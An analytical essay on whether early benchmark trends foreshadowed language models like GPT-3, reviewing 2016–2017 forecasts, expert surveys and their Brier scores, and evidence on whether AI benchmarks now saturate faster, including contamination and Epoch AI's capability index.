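The record can be read as a steady progression in which language models got better at prediction until their other abilities became good enough to use. The smooth averages and the LAMBADA forecast support this reading. The public reaction to ChatGPT also fits, since a small technical step can have a large effect if it makes a product worth using. In later notes on *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern described ChatGPT as a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient web interface, and wrote that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen how popular it would become.

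On the other reading, GPT-3 could pick up a task from its prompt, an ability that no earlier score had measured. The clearest evidence is an artificial exercise in which Brown and colleagues inserted random punctuation or spaces between the letters of a word and asked for the original. GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time from an instruction alone, 45% with one example and 67% with many. Such strings are unlikely to be common in its training text, so the model was probably working out much of the task from the examples. A SQuAD system from 2016 could not have attempted this, so it makes little sense to place the two on the same trend line.

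These readings conflict less than they seem to. Brown and colleagues found that the benefit of examples in the prompt generally grew with model size, without a sharp break on most tasks. Learning from a prompt therefore looks like a new kind of ability that then improved fairly gradually. A forecaster could have extended the trend once there were measurements, but nobody had begun measuring this ability by the end of 2016.

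Researchers disagreed about what GPT-3's scores meant even after seeing them. Gwern recalled that the consensus in May 2020 was disappointment, because such a large model had brought only moderate gains on the benchmarks. Half a year later, after people had spent months trying the model, researchers were calling the result an obvious extrapolation.

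## What people forecast from these data in 2016 and 2017

Several people made written forecasts in 2016 and 2017 from roughly the same scores. Their forecasts are more direct evidence of what the trends suggested to an informed reader than any trend line drawn today, because it is easy to call GPT-3 an obvious extrapolation now that it exists. The forecasters expected a good deal of progress on separate tasks and often got the amount about right, but they hardly mentioned language models.

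### A survey of trends from January 2017

The survey of AI progress covered language as well as ImageNet. Its author at first thought the ImageNet scores were levelling off, but withdrew that reading after replotting them in log error. For language, the author took three series from a wiki that computational linguists maintain. In the first, programs answered analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In the second, they picked the sentence that answers a question, and in the third, they judged whether one passage paraphrases another.

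Accuracy rose fairly steadily on all three tasks. Programs without any deep learning had matched the average college applicant on the analogies. Neural networks first appeared in the question-answering results in 2014 but did not do much better than the best system of 2013, and a different technique, matrix factorization, held the paraphrase record. The author concluded that deep learning had not beaten the trend on language tasks with enough history to plot, although it had brought a jump in image and speech recognition. The author speculated that deep learning might suit sensory data better than symbols.

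On translation, the author doubted that neural networks had improved BLEU scores at all. But most of the older scores in the comparison came from contests on other language pairs, such as Arabic–English and Korean–English, and BLEU scores for different pairs are not comparable. On a single English–German test, the record had just risen sharply. The author did mention that human judges rated Google's neural system much higher than its old one.

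The author left out perplexity, the Wikipedia compression results, SQuAD and the Winograd schemas. Including perplexity and SQuAD would have weakened the finding about language, since neural networks were by then far ahead of older methods on both the Penn Treebank and SQuAD. The Wikipedia results would have supported the finding, because the compressor PAQ8 still beat every network on that extract.

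The survey also came close to forecasting progress from scale. In games, its author saw playing strength rise as hardware and data grew exponentially, and described deep learning as a way to turn computing power into performance. For language, the author inferred weaker returns because accuracy had risen only about linearly while chips improved exponentially. The author had little confidence in this inference, and it is unsound, since better chips raise a score only if researchers use them. Eleven months before the survey, Google researchers had directly varied the size of the network on the One Billion Word benchmark and found steady gains from larger networks.

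The author concluded that nothing in the record suggested existing methods would soon lead to general AI. They had looked for estimates of how well systems carried skills from one domain to another, and found none. The missing language series would not have changed this, because each also tracked systems built for a single test.

### Miles Brundage's forecasts for 2017

On 4 January 2017, four days after the cut-off, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage published a list of forecasts with his confidence in each. He graded them a year later in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018).

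Brundage's most careful forecasts were about Atari video games. Researchers train a program on several dozen games, one at a time but with the same settings, and scale the results so that random play counts as 0% and a professional tester's play as 100%. In April 2016 he plotted the best median scores so far, fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to them, and predicted that the record at the end of the year would fall between the two. DeepMind then produced two new results, one near the bottom of his range and one near the top. He extended the same line and curve to make his forecast for 2017.

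| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score between 300% and 500% | 80% | Right |
| Best median Atari score between 400% and 500% | 60% | Right |
| Best mean Atari score between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | Right |
| A program matches a 2016 Atari method with 5% of the data | 70% | Right |
| Superhuman scores in Labyrinth, a set of 3D game tasks | 60% | Right |
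| Superhuman play of Montezuma's Revenge, a hard Atari game | 70% | Wrong |
| No human defeats the Go program AlphaGo | 90% | Right |
| Deep learning in one of the top three StarCraft programs | 60% | Wrong |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | Wrong |
| Something "really impressive" in transfer learning | 70% | Wrong |
| No human-level AI | 95% | Right |

To grade himself Brundage used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened:

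$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability given to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast adds 0.09 to the sum if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Brundage got 0.22, slightly better than chance. His sum of twelve terms includes a side forecast he had decided not to count, and without it the score is 0.21. He thought his quantitative extrapolations had done best, and the scores support this. The three Atari forecasts he read off a graph score 0.12, while the other eight score 0.25, no better than always answering 50%.

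This is a small success, though, because two of the three forecasts depended on the same result, a median of 434% from the Ape-X system, which used far more computing power than its predecessors. The best system that Brundage knew of with resources like those of 2016 reached only 223%. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher who helped with the grading, pointed out that such a comparison partly measures how many computers researchers have. The yearly trend therefore held because researchers used more and more computing power, as they later did for language models.

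The forecast on transfer learning is more relevant here. Brundage expected a striking case of a system applying what it had learned on one task to another, probably in games, and he named two techniques that might help a network learn several tasks in turn. Sebastian Ruder, the specialist he consulted, saw good progress in 2017 but no single achievement that most experts would have singled out. Brundage concluded that he had given too much weight to the topic's popularity. A year later, GPT and BERT provided a much clearer case of transfer, using text. Brundage was right that transfer mattered, but he expected the striking case too early and was looking for it in games.

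None of his graded forecasts was about a language model. The closest was part of his forecast on human-level AI, in which he predicted that computers would still lack fluent, all-purpose language at the end of 2017. In March 2016 he had also predicted impressive but limited dialogue systems from companies such as Google and IBM within a few years, though he considered this forecast probably too vague. He suggested that someone could extrapolate language benchmarks too, but wrote that he knew them less well. He bet on only one of his forecasts, which was about StarCraft.

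There was no comparable bet with odds on the Winograd schemas. The closest thing to a dated forecast came from the organiser Charles Ortiz, who doubted that anyone would pass the 2018 contest.

### The 2016 survey of researchers

We can't infer much about the field from one person's list. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a May and June 2016 survey of the researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21%) responded. They had even less evidence than a forecaster at the end of 2016, because the survey closed in the month SQuAD appeared, before the Winograd contest and Google's jump in translation.

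Each respondent considered four tasks, drawn at random from a list of 32. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could manage it in less than a year if it chose to. Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

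The two versions of the question should give the same forecast, but the fuller results in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) show that they often did not. The table below lists the main language tasks, and the last column gives later judgements of when AI achieved them.

| Task | Even chance, combined | Even chance, when asked for years | Chance within 10 years, when asked for a probability | Met |
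|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | 2021 | 50% | 2022 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2023 | 50% | – |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2024 | 2026 | 50% | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2023 | 25% | 2022–23 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2026 | 50% | 2022 |
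| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2026 | 40% | 2022 |
| Write a bestselling story or novel | 2049 | 2046 | 1% | – |

The dates for code and the three kinds of question come from a table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. The date for the essay comes from the blog Planned Obsolescence, which credits ChatGPT and GPT-4. Translation is harder to date because the task requires translating as well as a bilingual person with no training in translation, in most popular languages, including difficult ones, and BLEU does not measure that.

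Researchers were too pessimistic about most of these tasks, but how far off they were depends on how the question was asked. Those asked for years gave AI an even chance of writing the essay by about mid-2023, roughly half a year after ChatGPT's release, while those asked for probabilities put the even chance in 2036. Only about 20 people answered each version, so a few unusual answers could move a date considerably.

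All but a few of the 32 tasks were separate skills, and the clearest test of generality was playing a randomly chosen computer game as well as a novice after ten minutes. No question covered when a single system would write essays, answer questions and write code. Respondents did estimate when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answers implied a 50% chance by 2061. Neither kind of question helped predict something in between, such as GPT-3.

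The organisers also didn't ask how people had arrived at their dates, so nobody can tell how many had extended a benchmark trend. In response to another question, 74 respondents described what they saw as the main misunderstandings behind public fears about AI. Thirteen of the answers were that people underestimate how far off general AI is at the current pace, another nine that they underestimate the distance to general or open-ended abilities, and only two that they overestimate the distance.

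### How the survey's forecasts turned out

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked all 32 tasks in February 2023. The researchers had forecast that about nine would be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that ten were. After correcting two judgements, Levermore gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). The score would have been 0.26 if every forecast date had been one and a half times as far away, and 0.29 if every date had been closer by the same factor. On average, then, the researchers had the pace of progress about right.

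Researchers predicted the overall rate of progress better than they predicted which areas would advance. Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than they expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. These errors partly cancelled, so the forecasts were good overall despite consistently underestimating progress in language. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the trends of 2016 pointed to language models. The researchers saw Atari and Go programs improving quickly and expected that to continue, but they expected less from text.

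The Brier score is rough because Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability a respondent had been asked about. The median respondent gave the essay a 10% chance within two years and 50% within seven, so Levermore counted the forecast for five and a half years as 10%. Drawing a straight line between those two points gives 38%. If AI had met that milestone, the squared error would be 0.81 with Levermore's rounding and about 0.38 with the straight line.

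Opinions also differ on what counts as meeting a milestone. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) calculated that the 2016 respondents had expected about four milestones to be met by the start of 2022, but counted only two, in poker and Atari. They suspected that language models could already write the essay or answer the simple factual questions, but knew of nobody who had tested them. Asterisk's table, however, still lists the Atari milestone as unmet. Respondents understood the tasks as worded, but nobody had specified a test for them.

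### What changed their minds

Zhang and colleagues also ran a new survey in late 2019, after BERT and GPT-2. Its respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents had for 13 of 18 milestones, even though the new question required someone to achieve the task publicly. Statistical tests of this shift gave mixed results. The forecast for when AI would write a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, and Zhang and colleagues thought the new language models might explain the change. (Their 2016 figure is 2059 rather than 2049 because they averaged the answers differently.) The forecast for human-level AI barely changed.

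Grace's group repeated its survey in mid-2022, two years after GPT-3. According to Planned Obsolescence, researchers still expected AI to need years to write the essay and answer the open-ended questions, and it did both within months. This was a worse miss than the 2016 one, because data on how GPT-3's abilities grew with its size were already public.

The survey was next repeated in October 2023, with 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 original tasks and later for 11, for an average shift of one year. The date for machines outperforming people at every task moved much further. It had moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, despite the release of GPT-3, but it moved to 2047 in the following year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released.

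In both 2016 and 2023, researchers expected mathematics to be the last of the listed tasks that AI would learn to do. In 2016 they gave AI an even chance of routinely proving publishable theorems by about 2059. In 2023 they moved that date up to about 2045, and gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem like those of the Millennium Prize by about 2050.

Professional forecasters also underestimated language models, even when they had scores from actual models and were predicting only a year ahead. In mid-2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to forecast the best scores on two tests by June 2022. GPT-3 had scored 44% on MMLU, the collection of exam questions. The forecasters expected 57%, and the best model scored 68%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best early score was about 7%. The forecasters expected 13%, and the result was 50%. According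 to Planned Obsolescence, Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was even lower, though his predictions the following year were much closer.

These errors underestimated progress, whereas Brundage found that all of his had overestimated it. He was forecasting a year ahead in areas attracting a lot of attention. He cited Amara's law, which says that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The 2021 contest does not fit that pattern, since its forecasts also covered only a year. A simpler explanation is that people expected the most progress in areas that had recently impressed them, which in 2016 were games and speech.

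### From benchmark scores to jobs

In 2018 Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans used the Electronic Frontier Foundation's collection as its makers intended, to work out where AI would matter. They measured how fast scores had risen in each category, such as image recognition or translation, and linked the categories to 52 human abilities listed in an American database of occupations. An occupation got a high score if it relied heavily on abilities linked to categories that had improved quickly.

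The method was a sensible way to use the data, and more systematic than reading a few charts. But it needs a common scale for rates of progress in Atari points, BLEU and word error, and the choice of scale can change which category seems to be improving quickly. It also assumes that progress in a category affects only the abilities someone has linked to it. Better next-word prediction later led to better programming and question answering, a link nobody would have entered in 2018. Measures of this kind are therefore limited by the collection's lack of scores for general systems.

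### Those who expected more

Before 2017, a minority said they expected a great deal from larger networks or more text. They mostly did not base their arguments on test scores.

In their 2009 essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, the Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira observed that simple models trained on huge amounts of text beat elaborate models trained on less. They advised researchers to learn from unlabelled text because it was far more plentiful. This was good advice, and close to what OpenAI later did. But they had in mind large tables of word sequences as much as neural networks, and they didn't predict when any ability would appear.

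At a conference in December 2014, Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, presented a neural translation system and told the audience that a very big network trained on a big dataset was guaranteed to succeed. He reasoned that neurons are slow, so whatever a person does in a tenth of a second can take only about ten steps in sequence, and a large network with ten layers should be able to do it too. But the system had learned from translated sentences, and Sutskever, though confident in size, still assumed that someone would supply the right answers for training.

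Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, came closer to anticipating pretraining in December 2016. He compared intelligence to a cake in which learning to predict unlabelled data is the bulk, learning from labelled examples the icing, and learning from rewards the cherry on top. A listener could have inferred that the first kind of learning would soon matter more than any labelled benchmark. But LeCun's main example was predicting video, and he later became one of the best-known critics of the idea that text prediction could lead to human-level AI.

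Hutter and Mahoney singled out text prediction most clearly, arguing that good compression requires intelligence. They had a measure and a prize, but they did not forecast when a given score would bring a given ability.

People who did give dates usually based them on hardware trends. In 2002, long before any of the reading tests existed, the inventor Ray Kurzweil publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 at stake. Kurzweil relied on the growth of computing power and on progress in understanding the brain. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote at the end of 2011 that he expected human-level AI around 2028, with a wide margin of error. He also based his estimate largely on the growth of computing.

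In January 2016 Brundage wrote that he no longer thought massive progress within ten years implausible, and guessed that networks might train 100 times faster within three. Most researchers would have agreed that hardware mattered, but they did not conclude that AI would soon be able to write essays and code. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent thought that AI would have progressed half as much over the previous decade if the cost of computing had fallen much more slowly, the same effect as they expected from half as much progress in algorithms.

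The believers in scale look good now partly because people remember the ones who were right. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrongly predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Benchmarks could not have helped a forecaster in 2016 choose between Legg's 2028 and the surveyed researchers' 2061, because Legg had not derived his date from them and the researchers had not explained theirs. Experiments that varied the amount of text or the size of the network were better evidence, but they were still few and scattered.

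## Whether benchmarks have saturated faster since 2018

A forecaster can also look for a trend across benchmarks. If each generation of benchmarks saturated faster than the one before, a forecaster could extrapolate that trend without knowing anything about neural networks. Many researchers believe that benchmarks have been saturating faster, and they usually cite a single chart as evidence.

### The Dynabench chart

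Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, plotted the best scores over time on six popular tests: MNIST, Switchboard, ImageNet, the two versions of SQuAD, and GLUE, a collection of language tests from 2018. They wrote that machines once took decades to pass the human score but now routinely did so within a few years. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, a blog post that reprinted the chart, gives times of more than 15 years for MNIST and Switchboard and about a year for GLUE and SQuAD 2.0. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), which announced the project, gives about 18 years for MNIST, six for ImageNet and one for GLUE.

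The six tests use different kinds of score, so the chart converts them to a common scale. Kiela and three colleagues published the formula in 2023 on the blog of the company Contextual AI. If *X* is a system's score, *H* the human score and *B* the best score in the paper that introduced the test, the chart plots

$$\frac{X-H}{|B-H|}$$

so every curve starts at −1 and reaches 0 at the human score. SQuAD began at 51.0 and had reached 81.3 by December 2016. With a human score of 91.2, that is (81.3 − 91.2)/40.2, or about −0.25, so systems had closed three quarters of the gap in six months.

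The same vertical distance can represent very different amounts of progress. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues reported an error of 0.7% for their best system on MNIST, and a common estimate of human error is 0.2%. By the formula, the whole MNIST curve would cover half a percentage point, or about 50 of the 10,000 test digits. The 0.21% error from June 2013 is one test digit short of the human estimate, so that digit could determine whether MNIST took 15 years or 18 to reach it.

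Kiela and colleagues give no rule for choosing the six tests. The formula narrows the choice because it requires a starting score, a human score and results spread over some years, and many tests lack at least one of these. Still, choosing other old tests would have given a different result. Systems had nearly exhausted bAbI and CNN/Daily Mail within two years of their release. The Winograd schemas had been public for about eight years when a program first reached 90%, and LAMBADA lasted almost four years before GPT-3 matched the estimated human score. Tests released before 2018 lasted from under two years to over fifteen, and the chart's older examples are mostly among the longest-lasting.

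Even a complete list of solved tests would make lifetimes seem to shrink. Suppose a third of tests always last one year, a third last four years and a third last twelve. In 2021, the solved tests from 2005 would have an average lifetime of almost six years. Among tests from 2018, only those that last one year would have been solved, so the average would be one year. The apparent acceleration here comes entirely from leaving out the unsolved tests. When some patients are still alive at the end of a study, medical researchers avoid the same problem by including those patients in the calculation. The Dynabench chart has no such correction.

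### Seven tests with their dates

The table compares the benchmarks' starting scores and dates. SuperGLUE is the harder successor to GLUE, MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions that non-experts struggle to answer even with a search engine. The last column gives the average yearly fall in error as scores rose from the starting score to the human score.

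| Test | Released | Best score at release | Human score | Human score passed | Months | Yearly fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest | 2010 | 71.8% | 94.9% | February 2015 | about 54 | 32% |
| SQuAD | June 2016 | 51.0 | 91.2 | September 2018 | 27 | 53% |
| GLUE | April 2018 | about 70 | 87.1 | June 2019 | 14 | 51% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | June 2018 | 66.3 | 89.5 | March 2019 | 9 | 79% |
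| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | January 2021 | 20 | 46% |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | 89.8% | December 2023 | 39 | 41% |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 39% | 70% | September 2024 | 10 | 57% |

(Most of the starting and human scores come from the papers that introduced the tests. Other researchers measured the human score on GLUE a year after its release, and OpenAI measured the expert score on GPQA, using the hardest part of the test.)

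GLUE did saturate surprisingly fast. Its creators, as quoted by Kiela and colleagues, had written that solving it was "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods". But the table shows no steady shortening since then: GLUE lasted 14 months, and the later benchmarks lasted 9, 20, 39 and 10 months. Contextual AI states in a post that SuperGLUE saturated even faster than GLUE, but by these dates it lasted six months longer. Contextual AI also observes in that post that curves became slightly less steep after GPT-3, which is consistent with MMLU's long life.

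The rates in the last column do not rise steadily either. SQuAD, from 2016, improved about as fast as GLUE and faster than SuperGLUE or MMLU. The clear difference is that the language tests improved faster than ImageNet, and SQuAD was already doing so before 2018. Seven famous tests are too few to rule out a modest change.

The measured time to saturation also depends on when the count starts. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reproduces a chart from the International AI Safety Report in which scores on PhD-level science questions rise from 33% to 70% within 15 months. GPQA was ten months old when a model passed 70%, so the 15 months presumably start with the release of a model older than the test.

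The most recent case is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Long Phan and colleagues released it in January 2025, when the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Error therefore fell by about 50% a year, close to the rate for SQuAD. The two scores are not quite comparable, because the later model could use tools. The first score was also artificially low, because Phan and colleagues had rejected questions that leading models answered correctly. A new model with the same ability but different weaknesses would have scored higher than 8%. The test has no human score for comparison, because nobody is an expert in all its subjects.

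### Counting saturated tests

Several groups have studied many benchmarks at once instead of relying on famous examples. Their results confirm that saturation is common, but give much less evidence about whether it has become faster.

The largest survey, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Barbosa-Silva, Ott and colleagues, 2022), uses data from Papers With Code, a website where researchers recorded results. Its first version covered 1,688 language and vision benchmarks and sorted 115 curves of record accuracy by shape. In 81 of them, scores rose early and then flattened. Another 23 grew steadily, and 11 stagnated before a sudden jump. The final version covers 3,765 benchmarks and puts only 378 of 1,079 curves in the flattening group. The share of flattening curves fell from 70% to 35% between versions, so it is sensitive to the choice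 of data and method.

The curve shapes in the first version don't show how quickly benchmarks saturated, because Barbosa-Silva and colleagues stretched each curve to the same width, from its first result to its last. A test that lasted ten months therefore looks the same as one that lasted ten years. They also measured height relative to the best score so far, so a test on which every system is stuck at 40% can look as saturated as one on which systems score 99%. They conclude that early flattening was especially marked in recent years, but their data end in 2021, and by their estimate the website had captured only about a third of record results.

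Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, used a simpler definition. They listed 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present their models, and counted a benchmark as saturated if any of the models had reached 80%. By about August 2025, 27 were saturated. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024 and two from earlier. At most 73% of the listed benchmarks from before 2025 (27 of 37) were therefore saturated. This suggests a weaker conclusion than Deveci and Ataman's, which was that the companies' models had surpassed nearly all benchmarks from before 2025.

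Under the 80% rule, older tests also saturated quickly. SQuAD passed 80 F1 after five months, and the ImageNet contest passed 80% accuracy in its third year. On Switchboard, the first score in Eckersley and Nasser's series was already above 80%. Anyone who compares how long old tests took to reach the human score with how long new ones take to reach 80% will find an acceleration even if tests are not saturating any faster.

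Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks typically saturate in one to three years. It does not explain how it arrived at this range, but the language tests in the table above roughly fit it.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, offer the most careful definition. They call a benchmark saturated when its data can no longer reliably separate the best models and scores are near the highest level anyone has observed. Human performance plays no part, because models can pass people and still differ from one another. If *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models on a test of *n* questions, the index is

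$$S=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right], \qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

An index near 1 means the gap between the models is small compared with the uncertainty in their scores. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √*n*, rather than the usual *n*, so that a few very large tests do not dominate the results.

That choice has a large effect. On a test of 10,000 questions with scores of 90% and 88%, their formula gives an uncertainty of 4.4 percentage points and an index of 0.82, which they classify as high. The ordinary formula gives an uncertainty of 0.44 points and an index of almost zero. When they tried the ordinary formula on their data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, although the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed. The index therefore works better for comparing tests than for counting how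 many are saturated. It also doesn't separately check whether scores are near the ceiling, so a benchmark on which five models tied at 40% would count as saturated.

By this measure, 29 of 60 text benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the three age groups were similar in size, this 12-point difference would have a standard error of about 16 points.

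### What a snapshot can reveal about speed

Akhtar and colleagues looked at each benchmark once, using the scores available at the time. A snapshot can show that many recent benchmarks are already saturated. Showing that benchmarks saturate sooner than they used to would require similar snapshots from earlier years, or the date each benchmark saturated.

The weak effect of age is puzzling. Suppose that the tests under two years old were one year old on average, and that each year the same share of the tests not yet saturated became saturated. If 43% saturated in the first year, 94% should be saturated after five, but the observed figure for older tests was 54.5%.

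One possible explanation is that new tests saturate much faster than old ones did, which would support the popular claim. Another is that the sample favors old tests that were slow to saturate. Akhtar and colleagues took many of their benchmarks from companies' reports and required each of these to appear in at least five reports. Deveci and Ataman found that companies tend to stop reporting a test once their models do well on it, so old tests that remain in use are probably unusually durable. A third possibility is that saturation can reverse, as when a new method separates five models that had been tied. The snapshot fits all three explanations, and the bias toward durable old tests seems strong enough that it would be unwise to read the result as evidence of acceleration.

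### Starting closer to the human score

A test's lifetime depends on both the distance to the human score and the speed of improvement. If *e*₀ is the error at release, *e*ₕ the human error and *r* the yearly fall in log error, then

$$\text{lifetime}=\frac{\ln(e_0/e_h)}{r}$$

The starting error was 5.5 times the human error on ImageNet but only about 2.3 times on GLUE. Systems took 4.5 years to reach the human score on ImageNet. If GLUE's error had fallen at ImageNet's average pace, they would have taken about 2.2 years on GLUE, but they took 1.2. The smaller starting gap halved the time, and faster improvement roughly halved it again. The first halving is due to the test's design, so it is not evidence about the pace of AI.

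Test designers know about this problem. Meta AI warned in 2020 against new benchmarks so easy that they quickly become outdated or so hard that every system fails. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a starting score between 0.1% and 10%, and considers a test obsolete if the best model starts at 80%. Humanity's Last Exam met this recommendation and still lost most of its difficulty in under two years.

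Dynabench was an attempt to avoid fixed tests. People write questions that fool the best current model, researchers train a new model on them, and the process starts again. In one earlier project of this kind, models that scored above 90% on ordinary questions about whether one statement follows from another could not exceed 50% on the later rounds. Such a test can stay difficult for much longer than a fixed one, but its questions change whenever the models improve, so a forecaster would have no single series of scores to extend.

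### Pretraining and the number of researchers

The rapid saturation of GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 is largely one case rather than two. Both tests appeared in spring or early summer 2018, and BERT raised the records on both that October. Later systems built on BERT then passed the human scores. Researchers would probably have designed harder tests if BERT had come two years earlier, while both tests would have taken longer to saturate if it had come two years later, and the Dynabench chart would then have looked much less dramatic.

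Pretraining also removed a delay that affected older tests, because researchers no longer had to design and train a network for each test's format. They can now run the best available models on a new test the day it is released. This should shorten the early stage, in which researchers apply known methods to a new problem, though it also tends to raise the starting score.

More researchers per test would also make benchmarks saturate faster. The field grew quickly after 2012, but so did the number of tests. Barbosa-Silva and colleagues found that the creation of language benchmarks accelerated strongly in 2016 and continued at a high rate in 2018 and 2019. By 2020, for the first time, language benchmarks without a new record outnumbered those with one. Researchers' attention was also very uneven. Among datasets with first results in 2018, the median number of papers reporting results was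 14 in a sample of popular datasets and two in a sample of unpopular ones.

Akhtar and colleagues tested whether the attention a benchmark gets predicts its saturation. Widely cited benchmarks were more saturated, but they were also older. After an adjustment for age, saturation's correlation with citations was 0.22 and not significant, and its correlation with appearances in company reports was only 0.05. With 60 benchmarks, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Barbosa-Silva and colleagues also found that few of the papers citing a dataset report results on it, so citations are a rough guide to effort.

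### Contamination and flawed questions

A test can also seem solved because its answers have leaked into the training data, a problem known as contamination. Contamination may have helped later models, which learn from much of the public web. It explains the Dynabench cases poorly, because the organisers of GLUE and SQuAD kept the test answers private.

If contamination were the main cause of saturation, private tests should last longer than public ones. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference and rejected the hypothesis that public tests saturate faster, but their sample contained only four private tests, too few to support that conclusion. Deveci and Ataman are more cautious, saying that it is generally not known how much of the saturation comes from contamination and how much from better models.

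Flawed questions can produce high scores even when a test hasn't leaked. Meta AI gives the example of "how many" questions about images, where the answer is often "2", so a program can do well by guessing it. According to *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, researchers now discover such flaws much sooner after a test appears. That could shorten a test's useful life even if systems improved no faster, since researchers may abandon a test when they learn that its scores mean little.

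Errors in a test can also make it saturate sooner by lowering the highest achievable score, as unanswerable questions did on CNN/Daily Mail. A recent example is SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair faults in real software. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly depended on whether a model had seen the software in training, so contamination raised scores while the faulty checks lowered them.

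### Joining tests into one index

To find out whether AI itself has sped up, researchers need a measure that outlasts any one test. Epoch AI builds such an index by linking many benchmarks through the models they have in common. Epoch AI assumes that the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α measures how steeply scores rise with ability. One version of the index used 1,123 results from 147 models and 39 benchmarks. If some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, the results place the two tests on the same scale. When models saturate the easy test, the hard one continues the series.

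The index suggests a real but recent acceleration. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Earlier models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. An older Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15.

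The formula converts these rates into benchmark lifetimes. On a set of practice problems for a mathematics competition, GPT-4o scored 6% with an index of about 128, and GPT-5 scored 91% with an index of about 150. Based on these two results, a rise from 10% to 90% on this test takes about 18 index points. The rise would take three years at 6 points a year and about 16 months at 14 points a year. Faster progress can thus explain much of the short life of mathematics tests since 2024.

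It probably explains less elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted later results on four measures of ability. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. They rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and companies can easily reward a model for correct ones. The fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had little data from before the reasoning models.

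The index starts too late to cover GLUE. Its regular data begin in 2023, and Epoch AI's extension reaches back only to December 2021. Epoch AI warned that the earlier estimates were very uncertain, and it describes the work as an early attempt.

### The slow year of 2022

Any claim that saturation keeps getting faster has to account for 2022. Researchers for the 2023 AI Index examined about 50 benchmarks and found minimal progress on most of them that year. Vanessa Parli, a member of the index's steering committee, said in Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) that the researchers had left some benchmarks out of the report for this reason. The best accuracy on ImageNet was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022. The error rate therefore fell by about 1%, compared with 35% a year between 2012 and 2016.

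Parli's explanation was that the tests had little room left for improvement. Scores on most had reached 80% to 90%, and on a test of questions about images the best system scored 84.3%, above the human score of about 80%. This explanation seems mostly right, because scores on newer tests such as MMLU and MATH were rising quickly at the time.

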